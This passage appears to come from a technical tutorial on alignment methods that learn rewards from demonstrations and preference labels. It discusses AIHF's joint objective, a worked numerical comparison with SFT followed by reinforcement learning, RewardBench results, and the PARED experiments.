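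RFT improved on both SFT models in average score and win rate, but Beaver both selected the demonstrations and supplied the scores. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that the learned reward recovered some of Beaver's preferences from examples Beaver had picked, but it is weaker evidence of quality by an independent standard. Li and colleagues also describe their methods as robust to low-quality demonstrations, but this experiment does not test that claim, because the selection removed the weak demonstrations before RFT began.

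### One reward for demonstrations and labels

Preference labels can correct a reward that relies too much on a response's origin, because both responses in a labelled pair often come from the same kind of model. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits a single reward to both demonstrations and preferences, using a method called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). The conference version appeared at ICLR 2025 as *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*.

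As Zeng and colleagues write it, AIHF maximises

γ · average of log π_φ(y|x) + α · average of log σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) ),

where π_φ is again the optimal policy for the reward r_φ. The first average runs over demonstrations and the second over labelled pairs. The gradient combines the two updates derived earlier:

(γ/β) [ ∇r_φ(x, y) − ∇r_φ(x, ỹ) ] + α σ(−m) [ ∇r_φ(x, y⁺) − ∇r_φ(x, y⁻) ],

with m as the margin of the labelled pair. Setting γ = 0 leaves ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, and α = 0 leaves learning from demonstrations alone. Only the ratio γ/α affects the best reward, so the 2024 paper fixes α at 1. Both terms are averages, so a larger data set does not automatically count for more. The main experiment had 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 labelled pairs, and giving every example equal weight would require γ/α to be about 3.4.

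AIHF can give a different result from the usual two stages, SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Suppose there are two possible responses, y1 and y3, 20 of 100 demonstrations are y1, and judges prefer y1 in three of four comparisons. With β = 1, SFT gives y1 odds of 20 to 80, and reinforcement learning on the preference labels multiplies these odds by 3, so y1 ends with a probability of 43%. AIHF, with a uniform reference model and equal weight per example, pools the demonstrations and comparisons and gives y1 a probability of 23/104, or 22%, so the four labels have much less influence than in the two-stage method. With 4,000 labels in the same proportion, the two-stage result is still 43%, while the AIHF result rises to 74%.

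Li, Zeng and colleagues consider the joint estimate more robust when one kind of data is scarce. That holds if the demonstrations and the labels reflect the same preferences. If the demonstrators were mediocre writers and the judges were discerning, many weak demonstrations could outweigh a few good labels in the joint estimate. The two-stage method may suit that case better, because it starts from the demonstrations and uses the labels to correct them.

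### The RewardBench scores

RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, so guessing yields about 50%. Zeng and colleagues compared three rewards, all starting from the same Mistral-7B model after SFT. The average also includes a fourth category, Chat:

| Reward | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of a DPO model | 55.92% | 64.14% | 47.33% | 51.21% |
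| Bradley–Terry reward, preference labels only | 56.58% | 63.69% | 69.22% | 71.15% |
| AIHF reward, labels and demonstrations | 55.37% | 63.98% | 76.75% | 72.63% |

Adding demonstrations raised the average by 1.48 points. The whole gain came from Reasoning, which rose by 7.53 points, while the average over the other three categories fell by about half a point. The AIHF reward also had more training data, so some of the improvement might come from the amount of data rather than the joint objective.

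For the demonstration part, its training pairs matched UltraChat responses with samples from a model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. Sun and van der Schaar consider such pairs especially prone to cues about a response's origin, because the two sources are already close in quality. The labels may have limited the effect of these cues.

The low DPO score does not show that implicit rewards must rank responses badly. The averages imply that this model scored only about 37% on Chat, which is so far below guessing that it suggests a systematic bias, perhaps towards length, or a problem with this particular model or its evaluation.

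Zeng and colleagues report that a reward learned from demonstrations alone ranked RewardBench pairs better than both SPIN's implicit reward and the SFT model's log-probabilities. This counts against the view that such rewards detect only whether a response came from the demonstrator or the model, since neither response in a test pair has to come from the demonstrator.

### Is a separate reward worth the cost?

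An explicit reward requires a second model, or a second role for the same model. It also requires a reinforcement-learning stage, which can exploit the reward's errors, as the length experiment showed. But Zeng and colleagues expect this approach to generalise better, because the reward can rate responses that appear in no data set and the policy then trains on its own output. In their experiment, the explicit-reward method kept improving on MT-Bench in the second round, while SPIN collapsed.

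They also give a theoretical reason. A model trained by SFT sees only the expert's prefixes, so one mistake can put it in a situation it was not trained on. If it makes a first mistake with probability 0.001 per token and every later token is then wrong too, a response of 100 tokens contains about 5 wrong tokens on average. If it recovers at once, the average is 0.1. Without recovery, errors grow with the square of the length. But the same tutorial cites a more recent analysis in which the guarantees for SFT do not worsen with length if its loss is minimised exactly. It also describes offline inverse reinforcement learning, which retains diversity without new samples, so some benefits of learning a reward may not depend on generating them.

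Methods without a separate reward model often perform nearly as well as those with one. Li, Zeng and colleagues tested two such versions of AIHF: one adds an SFT term to DPO, and the other adds a SPIN-like contrast. The full method had the highest average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but both versions scored within about half a point of it. All three beat Zephyr-7B-beta. The paper lists that model as the standard reinforcement-learning baseline, but its developers trained it with DPO, so the comparison provides little evidence about explicit rewards.

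In the PARED experiments, the 95% intervals for DPO and PARED after SFT overlap. Sun and van der Schaar found that DPO with demonstrations preferred over the initial model's samples worked better than DPO on human preference labels for both of their tasks. But the demonstrations came from GPT-4, so the stronger teacher may explain the difference.

With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT alone did better than PARED alone on the Qwen model. With only 500, PARED did better, with a win rate of 64.6% to SFT's 57.9%. A reward may make better use of a small data set because the policy can keep training on new responses after the demonstrations run out. However, PARED also used scores from a much larger model, and SFT did not.
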